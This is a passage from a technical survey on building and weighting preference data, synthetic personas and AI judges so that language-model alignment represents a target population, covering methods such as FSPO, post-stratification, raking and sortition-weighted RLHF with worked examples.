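The past choices improved the judge's predictions, but demographics and personas alone did not. Personas helped a smaller model more. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 53.7% to 59.2% on Chatbot Arena when it wrote personas using instructions that Ryan and colleagues had refined with the 70B model. Each additional comparison per user also added about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena.

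The last row of the table matters most for a target population. The reward model in that row had no description of the individual user, but it had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons on the same two services. It beat every judge that had personal information, and adding personas and examples to it made no clear difference. A developer who can collect many comparisons from the target population should probably do that before describing its members one by one. The resulting model still has the faults of pooling, so individual histories remain useful where members disagree.

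The personas were only loosely tied to their users. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56.1% of the personas strongly matched what their own user had written, but when it compared personas with a random participant's statement, 46% or 47% still matched strongly. Much of what the personas contain is therefore true of many users, who tend to want clear, accurate answers.

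Researchers can also build profiles from what people post publicly. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, summarized the posts of 826 users of the social network Bluesky into short profiles. A language model listed the interests and traits in each user's posts, removed duplicates and contradictions, and wrote a biography without identifying details. The researchers then had a model predict each person's likes and answers, and trained other models on the predictions. The results were better than with invented profiles in 13 of 15 recommendation tests, which covered films, books and news. The Bluesky profiles also covered far more ages and countries. They did not improve predictions of PRISM users' preferences, which Li and colleagues attribute to having to fit the profiles into PRISM's fixed categories.

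### Practising on synthetic users

A model can also learn in advance how to interpret a handful of choices. *FSPO* trains the model on synthetic users and needs real people only afterwards. Each training example contains several choices by one synthetic user, followed by a new prompt. A loss related to DPO's then raises the probability of the response that this user prefers. Because tastes differ between users, the model can do well only by inferring each user's tastes from the choices in the example.

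For general questions, such as what to do at the weekend, the researchers created 1,500 personas from combinations of age, gender and region. Two further tasks, on reviews and on explanations for different levels of education, brought the total to over a million preferences. To get varied responses, they had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each. An AI judge with the persona in its prompt evaluated every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs where the order changed its verdict.

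Many personas were too vague to show which response the person would prefer. One described a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals, which doesn't indicate how she would like to start a career in digital marketing. In such cases GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a line to the persona justifying the choice, for example that she prefers hands-on experience. After many such additions, the judge's uncertainty about a typical label fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly equivalent to going from a 66:34 split to a 97:3 split.

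Because the added traits are random, the synthetic users don't represent any population. This matters less than it would in a dataset like PERSONA, since they serve only to train the model to learn from choices. Information about the target population comes later, from the choices of its real members.

In a study with 50 people recruited through Prolific, each participant chose between two responses to each of nine questions. A version of Llama 3.2 3B then used these choices to write personalized answers to 11 new questions. Participants preferred its answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained on the same data without personalization 72.3% of the time. The advantage over the original model was smaller than in earlier tests with synthetic users and an AI judge, where the personalized model won 82.6% of comparisons.

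The study is small and tightly controlled. Its questions were harmless requests for recommendations, and the competing answers were similar in length, layout and number of viewpoints. Another useful test would be to have participants rate answers based on somebody else's nine choices. If they liked those almost as much, the gain would come from a generally more appealing style rather than from personalization. Even if the gain does come from personalization, nine choices between two options can distinguish at most 512 kinds of user.

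The researchers also applied the method to PRISM's human comparisons. It predicted 82.8% of the choices it had not seen, against 61.7% for a model trained on everyone's choices together. This is a much larger gain than Ryan and colleagues found on PRISM, possibly because they used only contested comparisons. Another possible reason is that PRISM users made many of their choices within the same few conversations, so the examples can closely resemble the choice being predicted.

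### Users as weighted reward models

A simulated user doesn't need a description at all. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, define each user as a mixture of ten existing reward models. If $r_b$ is the score that reward model *b* gives to response *y*, the score from user *i* is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{ib}\, r_b(x,y)$$

where the weights $w_{ib}$ are positive and add up to one. To take a case with only two reward models, suppose response A gets scores of 2 and 0 from them, and response B gets 1 and 3. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A 1.6 and B 1.4, and so prefers A. A user with equal weights gives A 1 and B 2, and prefers B. Drawing new weights at random creates a new user at almost no cost, and one setting controls how much the users differ. At one extreme nearly all of a user's weight falls on a single reward model, and at the other all users are close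 to the same average.

Zollo and colleagues created 1,000 such users and had them choose among eight good responses to each prompt. The most popular response won a majority on only about half of the prompts. When a reward model instead scored the responses for 500 written personas, that happened on close to 90% of prompts. The weighted users disagreed much more than the personas did, but this doesn't show that their disagreements are realistic, since users who chose at random would disagree even more.

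Zollo and colleagues compared the simulated users with people by having the simulated users answer questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys. The representativeness score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one group's distribution of answers into the other's. The simulated users scored 0.839 against the US population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study.

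This sounds close to perfect, but a high score is easy to get. Suppose a question has four ordered answers and a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among them. Simulated users who answer completely at random give each option 25%. If the largest possible distance counts as 1, the two distributions are 0.17 apart, so random answers score 0.83. The simulated users' results for particular groups suggest that the score tells us little about any one group:

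| Group | Simulated users | OpenAI's ada |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.834 | 0.804 |
| Republicans | 0.812 | 0.805 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.840 | 0.828 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.818 | 0.800 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The same 1,000 users supplied the answers in every row. They can't represent both Democrats and Republicans on questions that divide the two, yet they score above 0.8 for both. Ada, a small early language model, scores nearly as high. The 0.839 shows that the users' answers are spread about as widely as Americans' answers, or at least match that spread not much worse than random answers would. It doesn't show that any particular user resembles a real person, or that the pool would choose the same chatbot responses as Americans. Zollo and colleagues claim neither, and state that they have not tested the users for alignment with any subgroup. They offer the users as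 a test bed for personalization methods, which is useful because the correct preferences are known exactly.

### Learning the weights from private data

A developer can make weighted users represent real people by fitting the weights to real choices. DPPrefSyn, a method from *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026), does something similar for organizations that hold comparisons they can't share. A hospital's chatbot logs, for example, may reveal both what patients asked and what they thought of the replies.

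The method converts each response, together with its prompt, into an embedding. It subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's and compresses the difference to 20 numbers. It then groups pairs with similar differences into clusters, usually five. For each cluster, it uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward model, which is a set of weights on the 20 numbers. A language model then writes five responses to each of a set of public prompts. For each prompt, the method draws one cluster at random, with probabilities equal to the clusters' shares of the private pairs. That cluster's reward model scores the five responses, and the best and worst become a new preference pair unless their scores are too close.

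The steps that learn from private data add random noise to satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much any single entry can affect the result. The constant ε sets the limit. When ε is 2, changing one entry can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 7.4, apart from a very small allowance. An entry is one comparison, not one person, so a patient who made 50 comparisons has weaker protection.

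Gao and Yang trained the small model Pythia-2.8B on the synthetic pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the responses people had preferred. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with the privacy parameter ε set to 2, the model won 56.48% of comparisons. Its win rate was 37.02% when trained on the real data with the same privacy guarantee, and 38.72% when trained on the real data without privacy protection.

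Synthetic data can outperform the real data it came from because a more capable model wrote the new responses. Most of the gain appeared before DPO. Pythia was already winning 55.21% of comparisons when it had only learned to imitate the preferred responses. The choice of generator also mattered a great deal. In a test with a different dataset, Llama 3 8B won about 60% of comparisons after training on responses from a Qwen model, 42% after training on responses from another Llama model, and 46% after training on the real data. Gao and Yang report that their method kept its lead in other tests where both approaches used the same prompts or the same generator.

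None of these tests measures whether the synthetic pairs represent the people behind the private data. Using several clusters worked better than using one, which suggests that the clusters capture real differences. But they group comparisons rather than people, so one patient's choices can be spread across several clusters, and frequent users have more influence. To limit privacy loss, the method also discards clusters with too few pairs, which could remove a small group's preferences entirely.

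### Matching the method to the population

| Source | What it needs from real people | What a model or formula adds | Whom it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Individual answers to a value survey | Situations and both responses | Residents of surveyed countries |
| Ryan and colleagues | At least five comparisons per user | Reasons for the choices | People already using a service |
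| *FSPO* | About nine comparisons per user | Training on synthetic users | Anyone willing to make a few choices |
| Zollo and colleagues | Nothing | The users themselves | No particular population |
| Gao and Yang | Thousands of private comparisons | New responses to public prompts | Whoever made the comparisons |

Surveys reach the most people, including those who have never used a chatbot. They are a good starting point for a new service in a country with few recorded comparisons. PRISM has only one participant from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe, while the Integrated Values Survey has national samples from both. But surveys cover only the subjects their designers chose, so a developer can learn from this one what Zimbabweans think about obedience in children, but not whether they like bullet points in a chatbot's answers.

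National surveys also include few people from small populations. If nurses are 1% of adults, a survey of 1,200 people will include about 12 of them, and none of its questions will concern how to present the dose of a drug. A bank with millions of chats may have better data if its customers have compared responses, not just read them, but its records would still represent only current customers.

The developer of the nurses' chatbot could recruit 200 nurses and have each make nine choices. These 1,800 comparisons would cost roughly $1,800 or more at the usual price of a human label. A model trained as in *FSPO* could then predict what each nurse would choose on thousands of other pairs. To see how far to trust the predictions, the developer could check them against 50 further choices from each of a few nurses. The 200 nurses would also have to resemble the country's nurses, or the synthetic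 labels would reproduce the volunteers' unrepresentative tastes on a larger scale.

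## How are annotators sampled and weighted to match the target population?

Annotators rarely match the makeup of the target population. Volunteers annotating data for a nursing chatbot, for example, might include too many hospital nurses and too few from care homes. A developer can correct this by choosing annotators more carefully or by giving some annotators' responses more weight. Survey researchers have long done both, and their formulas need little change for preference data.

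### Quotas and post-stratification

Quota sampling fixes the number of annotators in each category in advance. If 60% of a country's nurses work in hospitals, 25% in clinics and 15% in care homes, a panel of 200 needs 120, 50 and 30 of them. The developer turns away hospital nurses after the 120th. The quotas guarantee only the right mix of workplaces, so the 30 care-home nurses may still all be people who enjoy trying out new software.

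Post-stratification corrects the mix after the judgements are in. It sorts annotators into cells, such as age groups, and gives everyone in cell *c* the weight

$$w_c = \frac{\text{share of } c \text{ in the target population}}{\text{share of } c \text{ in the annotator pool}}$$

Suppose a pool has 800 younger and 200 older annotators, while the target population is half younger and half older. Each younger annotator gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 80% of the younger annotators and 40% of the older ones prefer a brief answer, weighting lowers the overall share who prefer it from 72% to 60%.

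Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now rests on 200 people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted annotators that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640$$

The developer paid for 1,000 annotators, but the estimate is only as precise as one from 640. With 990 younger and 10 older annotators, each older annotator would get a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would drop to about 40. If one older annotator changed their answer, the result would move by 5 percentage points. Survey researchers often cap large weights for this reason, which makes the estimate steadier but means the weighted sample matches the target population slightly less well.

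The formula for effective sample size measures only this loss of precision. It doesn't measure whether the older annotators differ from other older people, and post-stratification assumes that they don't. Weighting helps to the extent that the attributes used for it predict the judgements. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age alone barely reduced the systematic bias.

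### Raking

Post-stratification on several attributes requires the target share of every combination of attributes and at least one annotator in each combination. Developers often know only the margins, which are the target shares for each attribute separately. Raking can be used with only these margins. It weights the pool to match one margin, then adjusts the weights to match the next, which slightly disturbs the first match, and repeats the process until all the margins fit. The table shows the weighted number of annotators in each cell when half the target population is under 45 and half has a degree.

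| | Under 45, degree | Under 45, no degree | 45 and over, degree | 45 and over, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| After fitting age | 333 | 167 | 250 | 250 |
| After fitting education | 286 | 200 | 214 | 300 |
| After further rounds | 293 | 207 | 207 | 293 |

Both margins now match, but the mix of age and education still partly reflects the pool, where graduates were more common among the young. The earlier example populations P and Q had these same margins, but a brief answer won 60% of comparisons in P and 45% in Q. With the same preferences, the raked pool gives 55% whether the target is P or Q.

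The error can be small when the pool already has realistic combinations. Song and Hong compared Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of a million synthetic persona records released by Nvidia, with the official register of residents for April 2026. They measured each source's share of people in 204 cells, which are combinations of sex, age group and province. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, was 0.0181. This means the share of any subgroup built from those cells was off by at most 1.81 percentage points. Raking cut the distance to 0.0073, and post-stratification could remove it altogether because no cell was empty. The post-stratification weights ranged from 0.874 to 1.235, so they reduced precision by only about 0.2%.

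Much of the original distance came from a difference in dates. The unadjusted personas were only 0.0075 away from the January 2025 register, but the register shifted by 0.0160 over the next 15 months as the population aged. The personas were 0.0056 away from the 2024 census of Korean nationals, which excludes citizens living abroad. A developer therefore has to recompute the weights when the official figures change, and state the date and population definition used.

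### Weights in the preference loss

Training on weighted data means multiplying each annotator's loss by that annotator's weight. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the usual loss on the *j*-th of the $N_i$ preference pairs that annotator *i* labelled, from either a reward model or DPO. The weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ij}$$

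Dividing by $N_i$ makes each annotator count once before weighting, however many pairs they labelled. Suppose an older annotator with a weight of 2.5 labelled 50 pairs, and a younger one with a weight of 0.625 labelled 10. Each of the older annotator's pairs gets 2.5/50 = 0.05, and each of the younger one's gets 0.625/10 = 0.0625. A single label from the younger annotator has more influence, but the older annotator has four times as much influence overall. Without the division, the older annotator would have 20 times as much. If the developer wants to represent conversations instead of people, it can leave the division out, provided the number of pairs each annotator labelled reflects real use and not willingness to do paid labelling.

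Reweighting the training data can make a reward model much more accurate for users with rare preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained on reweighted data. On the simulated users that Zollo and colleagues built from mixtures of reward models, reweighting raised accuracy for users with rare preferences from 56.7% to 73.3%, and accuracy for the majority also rose slightly. On DSP, a benchmark of different preference styles, minority accuracy rose from 31.5% to 72.7%, while majority accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.4%. The ordinary model had done worse than guessing for the DSP minority because it applied the majority's preferences to people who wanted the opposite. The paper's own method, which trains a reward model for each group and then trains a single model to imitate them, reached 74.5% for the minority and kept the majority at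 78.7%.

Matching a population and raising accuracy for a minority are different aims. If a group makes up 15% of both the pool and the target, its post-stratification weight is 1, and weighting leaves training unchanged. Giving the group a higher weight is a decision about fairness. Even with correct weights, the data still describes an average user, but of the target population instead of the pool.

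### When the annotators are synthetic

A developer with 800 younger and 200 older synthetic annotators can generate 600 more older ones instead of giving the older group a weight of 2.5. With 800 in each group, all the weights are 1, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,600.

That number is misleading because the formula treats every annotator as an independent source of information, but the 600 new judgements all repeat one model's guess about how older people choose. If 40% of older people prefer the brief answer but the model's older personas prefer it 60% of the time, generating more judgements only brings the estimate closer to 60%. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use these same two percentages to illustrate false precision in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* In their example, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful with up to six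 simulated answers, and from about 18 onwards it misses the true value.

The method chooses how many simulated answers to use by testing different numbers on similar questions that real people have already answered. For each question, it builds an interval from the first *k* simulated answers and checks whether the interval contains the human average. It then picks the largest *k* for which the intervals rarely missed the human average, both at that *k* and at every smaller one. For yes-or-no questions, this *k* also estimates how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's.

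*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors of 16 current models with those of polls of randomly chosen people. If 60% of a population would answer yes, the squared error of a poll of *r* people, added over the two options, averages 0.48/*r*. A model whose squared error averages 0.02 on such questions is therefore as accurate as a poll of 24 people. Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, each model was as accurate as a poll of between 6 and 23 people. All 16 together were only as accurate as a poll of 25, compared with 207 if their errors had been unrelated, because the models mostly make the same mistakes. Having a model answer as 16 different personas did not consistently beat asking it directly for the percentages.

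In the same study, the strongest model was worth 27 members of a demographic or political subgroup in recent American polls. If that figure held for the older annotators in the example, adding synthetic annotators to the 200 real ones would be like recruiting 27 more people, no matter how many personas the developer generated. The model was worth 163 group members when its prompt included the real result for the whole population, so real answers from common cells can improve guesses about scarce ones. The poll questions were about opinions, and a model may be worth more or less when it predicts choices between chatbot responses.

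Weighting is still useful with synthetic annotators when the target population changes, as the Korean register did. A developer who has saved each persona's judgements can reweight them for the new target, or for several targets, instead of generating new ones. But weights cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes for every persona, and they change little when the mix is already close. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes synthetic panels whose demographic shares were off by up to 5.4 percentage points. Raking them to the correct margins changed the average error from 17.56 to 17.71 points when the models had to commit to answers, and from 10.64 to 10.60 when they gave probabilities. Each attribute had been assigned independently of the others, so this test could not show whether more realistic combinations would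 have reduced the error.

### A panel chosen by lottery

Citizens' assemblies face the same problem of unrepresentative volunteers, and many solve it by sortition, or selection by lot. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to preference data in a method they call Democratic Preference Optimization. They used data from the 1,394 people with usable ratings in PRISM and formed a pair whenever someone scored one response above another in the same turn of a conversation, which produced 57,750 pairs.

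To match the adult population of the United States, they set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so a category with 50% of American adults could have between 45% and 55% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

Many different panels of 145 meet the quotas. A procedure called LEXIMIN assigns each panel a probability of being drawn. It makes the lowest chance of a seat that any person has as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. People who are identical on the seven attributes get the same chance. In the pool of 800 younger and 200 older annotators, a panel of 100 with equal quotas would give each younger person a 6.25% chance and each older person a 25% chance. This is the same one-to-four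 ratio as with post-stratification weights.

The lottery can be used in two ways. The hard panel is a single draw, and training uses only its members' pairs. The soft panel keeps everybody's pairs and weights each person by $\pi_i$, their chance of a seat. Both count each person once, using the average loss $L_i$ defined above. The proof that they agree in expectation takes two steps. For a panel *S* with *k* members, the hard loss is the average of $L_i$ over the panel. Person *i* is in the panel with probability $\pi_i$, so averaging over all possible draws gives

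$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

Every panel has *k* members, so the probabilities $\pi_i$ add up to *k*. The right-hand side is therefore the weighted loss from before, with $w_i = \pi_i$. This equality holds for the loss of any given model, but a model trained on one panel may not resemble a model trained on the weighted pool, since a single panel can be unusual.

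Sana and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle. Every model answered all 3,000, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers five times, in random order. The last column shows how many of the four rival answers each model's answer beat on average.

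| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, soft weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the unweighted one with probability 0.618, and the soft panel's model beat it with probability 0.520. Models with one and three billion parameters ranked in the same order.

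### Why did one panel beat the weights?

The theory gives no reason to expect this result. If anything, it favours the soft weights, whose effective sample size is always at least the size of the panel, because no one's chance of being selected exceeds 1. The soft weights also come from the same lottery as the panel, so they have the same LEXIMIN protection of rare kinds of people. That protection therefore can't explain the panel's advantage over the soft weights, though Sana and colleagues suggest it as one reason their panel beat PRISM's US sample.

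Luck is one possible explanation for the result, since the experiment drew only one panel of 145 people and another draw could have produced a better or worse model. The confidence interval for the 0.618 (0.602 to 0.634) reflects variation in the rankings, not in the choice of panel.

Repetition could also explain the panel model's result. Every model received 3,538 updates, which meant two passes over the full data but about 20 over the panel's, so the panel's model moved further from its starting point. Sana and colleagues retrained it with 2,200 updates, which made the size of its change about equal to the others', and the models' ranking stayed the same. But 2,200 updates still amount to more than 12 passes over the panel's pairs. The two models trained on the least data also ranked first and second, as would be expected if repeated training on a small dataset helped regardless of who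 was in it. Training a model in the same way on data from 145 people sampled without quotas would help separate the effect of representation from the effect of size.

The small gain from the soft weights is also hard to interpret. Sana and colleagues describe counting each person once only for the two panel runs, so the most active raters probably had the most influence in the unweighted run. Some or all of the 0.520 could come from correcting for how many pairs each person contributed, rather than from matching American demographics. A run with equal weights for all 1,394 people would have been a useful comparison. The soft run also divided each batch's loss by the batch's total weight, which keeps the updates similar in size but weakens the weights' effect. The weight would cancel in a batch with one pair, but with about 33 pairs per batch here, the weakening was probably modest.

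The panel was less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 members came from PRISM's US study, while 27 came from the British one and most of the rest from other places. Sana and colleagues allowed this because a larger pool made the quotas easier to fill. But country was not among the seven attributes, and a married 40-year-old Catholic in Manchester may not want the same things as one in Ohio. Oddly, this panel did better than PRISM's US sample on principles that Americans had written, which makes it less likely that it did better by reflecting American values more closely.

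GPT-5.2 ranked the answers, with no Americans comparing them. Its repeated rankings agreed well with one another, and neither answer length nor position explains the result, but this shows only that it ranked consistently. It may have favoured clearer answers as well as answers closer to the principles. The experiment shows that choosing raters by lottery can change a model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the change was towards what Americans want.

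### Selecting personas by their answers

Demographic weights assume that people in the same cell have similar preferences. A developer with survey answers from real people can avoid this assumption by matching the personas' answers to the real ones directly. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a personality test. The researchers had a model summarize the posts of Reddit, Twitter and blog users into about 160,000 short personas. A language model then took a Big Five questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of a million people who had taken the test online.

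Their selection has two stages, the first of which starts from a density ratio. If $x_i$ is the list of answers for persona *i*, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\hat r_{\text{human}}(x_i)}{\hat r_{\text{persona}}(x_i)}$$

The numerator estimates how common answers like $x_i$ are among people, and the denominator estimates how common they are among personas. The ratio is a post-stratification weight computed without cells. If these answers are half as common among people as among personas, the weight is 0.5. To estimate each frequency, the method places a small bell curve on every recorded list of answers in that group and adds up the curves' heights at $x_i$.

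Hu and colleagues keep the 70% of personas with the highest weights and discard the rest, whereas exact importance weighting would draw personas with probabilities proportional to $w_i$. Suppose one type of person makes up 30% of the personas but 20% of the population, and every other type has a higher weight. Importance weighting would reduce this type's share to 20%, but the cutoff removes it entirely.

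The second stage uses optimal transport, a way of matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. The cost of matching persona *i* to person *j* is the squared difference between their answers, added up over the questions, with a weight $\omega_k$ for the importance of question *k*:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k \omega_k \, (x_{ik} - y_{jk})^2$$

A plan Γ states how much of each persona is assigned to each person. Every one of the *N* remaining personas must hand out the same total, 1/*N*, and every person must receive the same total. Among the plans that satisfy this, the method finds one with a low total cost, plus a term that spreads the matches out and speeds up the calculation. It then computes each persona's average cost and draws the final set with probabilities

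$$p_i \propto \exp(-\bar c_i / \tau), \qquad \bar c_i = N \sum_j \Gamma_{ij} C_{ij}$$

where τ sets how strongly a low cost counts. With τ at 1, a persona with a cost of 1 is drawn about 2.7 times as often as one with a cost of 2.

This also differs from importance weighting. Every persona has the same total weight in the plan, so the plan does not show which personas should count for more. The costs show this only roughly. Where personas outnumber real people, some must be matched to distant people, which raises their costs, and the method correctly draws them less often. But a realistic persona with unusual answers may also have few close matches and so be drawn too rarely, even though no other persona in the set resembles the people it represents.

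The table shows how far each set of 5,000 personas was from real people, averaged over four measures of distance, so lower is better. The first column also averages over three language models. The last column covers three questionnaires that were not used in the selection.

| Personas | Big Five test | Other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.441 |
| Bavard, a public collection | 0.383 | 0.337 |
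| Hu and colleagues, random choice | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| Hu and colleagues, after selection | 0.186 | 0.226 |

Selection reduced the distance by 29% on the test it was fitted to and by 5% on the others. On the new questionnaires, randomly chosen personas already had most of the advantage over other collections, so most of it came from building personas out of real people's posts. In five repeated runs with 1,000 personas each, the gains from selection were small but mostly consistent. Selection also improved three other persona collections, including Bavard, whose accuracy in simulating social science experiments rose from 68.5% to 70.8%.

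This selection depends on how a particular model answers when playing each persona. If the model makes every persona too agreeable, selection will favour disagreeable personas to compensate. The chosen set may then suit only that model, so a developer who changes the judge model should repeat the selection. The choice of questions also matters, because people who match on extraversion can still disagree about whether a chatbot's answer should be long or short.

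### A small set with fitted weights

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026), in *Prompts to Proxies*, look for any set of personas, with any weights, whose combined answers match a survey, without requiring each persona to correspond to some kind of person. In the first stage, they build a varied pool of up to 300 personas from a bank of attributes such as ideology and attitude to risk. After each round, they check which questions all the personas still answer in nearly the same way, and generate new personas designed to disagree on them.

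The second stage is a regression. Let $r_{ik}$ be the share of real people who chose option *k* on question *i*, and let $d_{j,ik}$ be 1 if persona *j* chose that option and 0 if not. The weights minimize

$$\sum_{i,k} \Big( r_{ik} - \sum_j w_j \, d_{j,ik} \Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

subject to adding up to one. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, and persona A answers yes and persona B no, then weights of 0.7 and 0.3 fit perfectly. If both answer yes to the next question, where only 60% of people do, no pair of weights can fit it, which is why the pool has to be varied. The term with α is meant to push most weights to zero and leave a small set.

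If the weights add up to one and none are negative, the penalty always equals α and has no effect on the choice of weights. It can affect the choice only if some weights may be negative, which the formula allows. But when the weights are used in a preference loss, a negative weight on a persona would push the model away from the responses that persona likes. A developer who trains with these weights should therefore rule out negative ones, which usually sets many weights to zero even without the penalty.

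Wang and colleagues tested the method on 14 surveys from Pew's American Trends Panel, holding back some questions from each. The mean squared error on the held-back questions was 0.014, a typical miss of about 12 percentage points per answer option. The same regression had an error of 0.026 with personas from a plain prompt and 0.029 with profiles from the PERSONA dataset. The weights mattered as much as the pool of personas, and replacing them with a simple average on one survey raised the error from 0.010 to 0.025. Each survey cost about 80 cents to simulate.

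Weighting cannot recover a view that none of the personas holds. Results for Hong Kong show its limits, with an error of 0.024, compared with about 0.015 for the United States and Britain. Personas written for the United States, with weights refitted to Hong Kong's answers, did better overall than personas written for Hong Kong because they were more varied. But they did worse on the questions where the two populations differed most, and their errors on those questions leaned towards American opinion.

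Matching each question's totals also doesn't guarantee that any single persona gives a believable combination of answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) found that adjusting simulated respondents to match the real totals made them more realistic as whole people than answers drawn independently for each question. They still did worse than a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical model that reproduces how answers go together. Unrealistic combinations matter little for a single pooled label, but more if the developer wants to split the judgements by group or learn what else people who prefer brief answers want.

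### Weights that stress what is distinctive

Some weights in preference training have nothing to do with matching a population. In Fair-PP, Zhou and colleagues weight questions instead of people, with the aim of making a model resemble one of their seven British personas and none of the others. They sort the target persona's answers into tiers by how many of the other personas gave the same answer. A question in tier *i* gets the weight

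$$W_i = \frac{T_i / N_i}{\sum_j T_j / N_j}$$

where $T_i$ is the tier's number and $N_i$ is how many questions it holds. Suppose tier 1 contains the answers that all seven personas share, and tier 7 those that only the target gave. If these two tiers hold 30% and 15% of the questions, each question in tier 7 gets 14 times the weight of one in tier 1. In total, the shared answers drop from 30% of the data to under 4% of the weight, and the unique ones rise from 15% to 25%.

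The weighting worked as Zhou and colleagues intended. They trained a small Llama model to answer as the "Disengaged Traditionalists" persona and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers. On short stories based on the test questions, compared with ordinary DPO, weighted DPO raised similarity to the target persona from 0.77 to 0.82 and lowered average similarity to the other six personas from 0.71 to 0.46.

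That fall may not be an improvement for a developer who wants to represent Disengaged Traditionalists. Real members of the segment agree with other Britons about many things, so a model trained mostly on their disagreements may become a caricature of them. Distinctive answers are useful for checking whether a model can tell two groups apart, but training data meant to represent a group should weight each opinion by how many members hold it, whether or not outsiders hold it too.

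## Do AI judges reproduce the judgements of real groups?

Weighting can give older annotators the correct share of the data, but the data represent older people only if the synthetic annotators judge as older people do. Researchers have tested this mostly with survey questions and ratings of short texts, and less often with choices between chatbot responses. Their findings seem to conflict because some studies asked the model to answer as one member of a group, while others asked it to estimate how the whole group would answer.

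### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares the AI judge with real members of the group who gave their own judgements of the same items. People who imitate a persona, as in PERSONA's human check, may share the model's stereotypes. The test also has to compare whole distributions of judgements, because two groups with the same average can be divided in very different ways.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. The men answered 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women answered 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups averaged 2.5.

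Earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance that Zollo and colleagues used, does register the difference. To turn the men's answers into the women's, half of them have to move one step, from 2 to 1, and a quarter have to move two steps, from 3 to 5. The distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. For a scale with *K* points, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}$$

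where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of answers at or below point *k* in the two distributions. The similarity score *s* runs from 0 to 1. A judge that reproduced the men's answers exactly would match the women's average perfectly but score only 0.75 against their distribution. With a preference pair there are only two options, so the distance is simply the difference between two shares. If 70% of nurses prefer response A and 90% of the synthetic nurses do, it is 0.2.

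These distances are hard to interpret without a reference point, and the human data itself is noisy. If 70% of a group prefer A, a sample of four members will miss that share by 19 percentage points on average, so even a perfect judge would appear to be that far off. With 100 members, the average miss is below 4 points. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) reports such a reference point. Its best personas, written from people's Bluesky posts, had average distances of 0.35 and 0.38 from the answers in two Pew surveys, compared with human reference values of 0.06 and 0.08. The three sets of personas compared differed by at most 0.05, which is small relative to their distance from the survey answers.

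### Whose judgements come out by default

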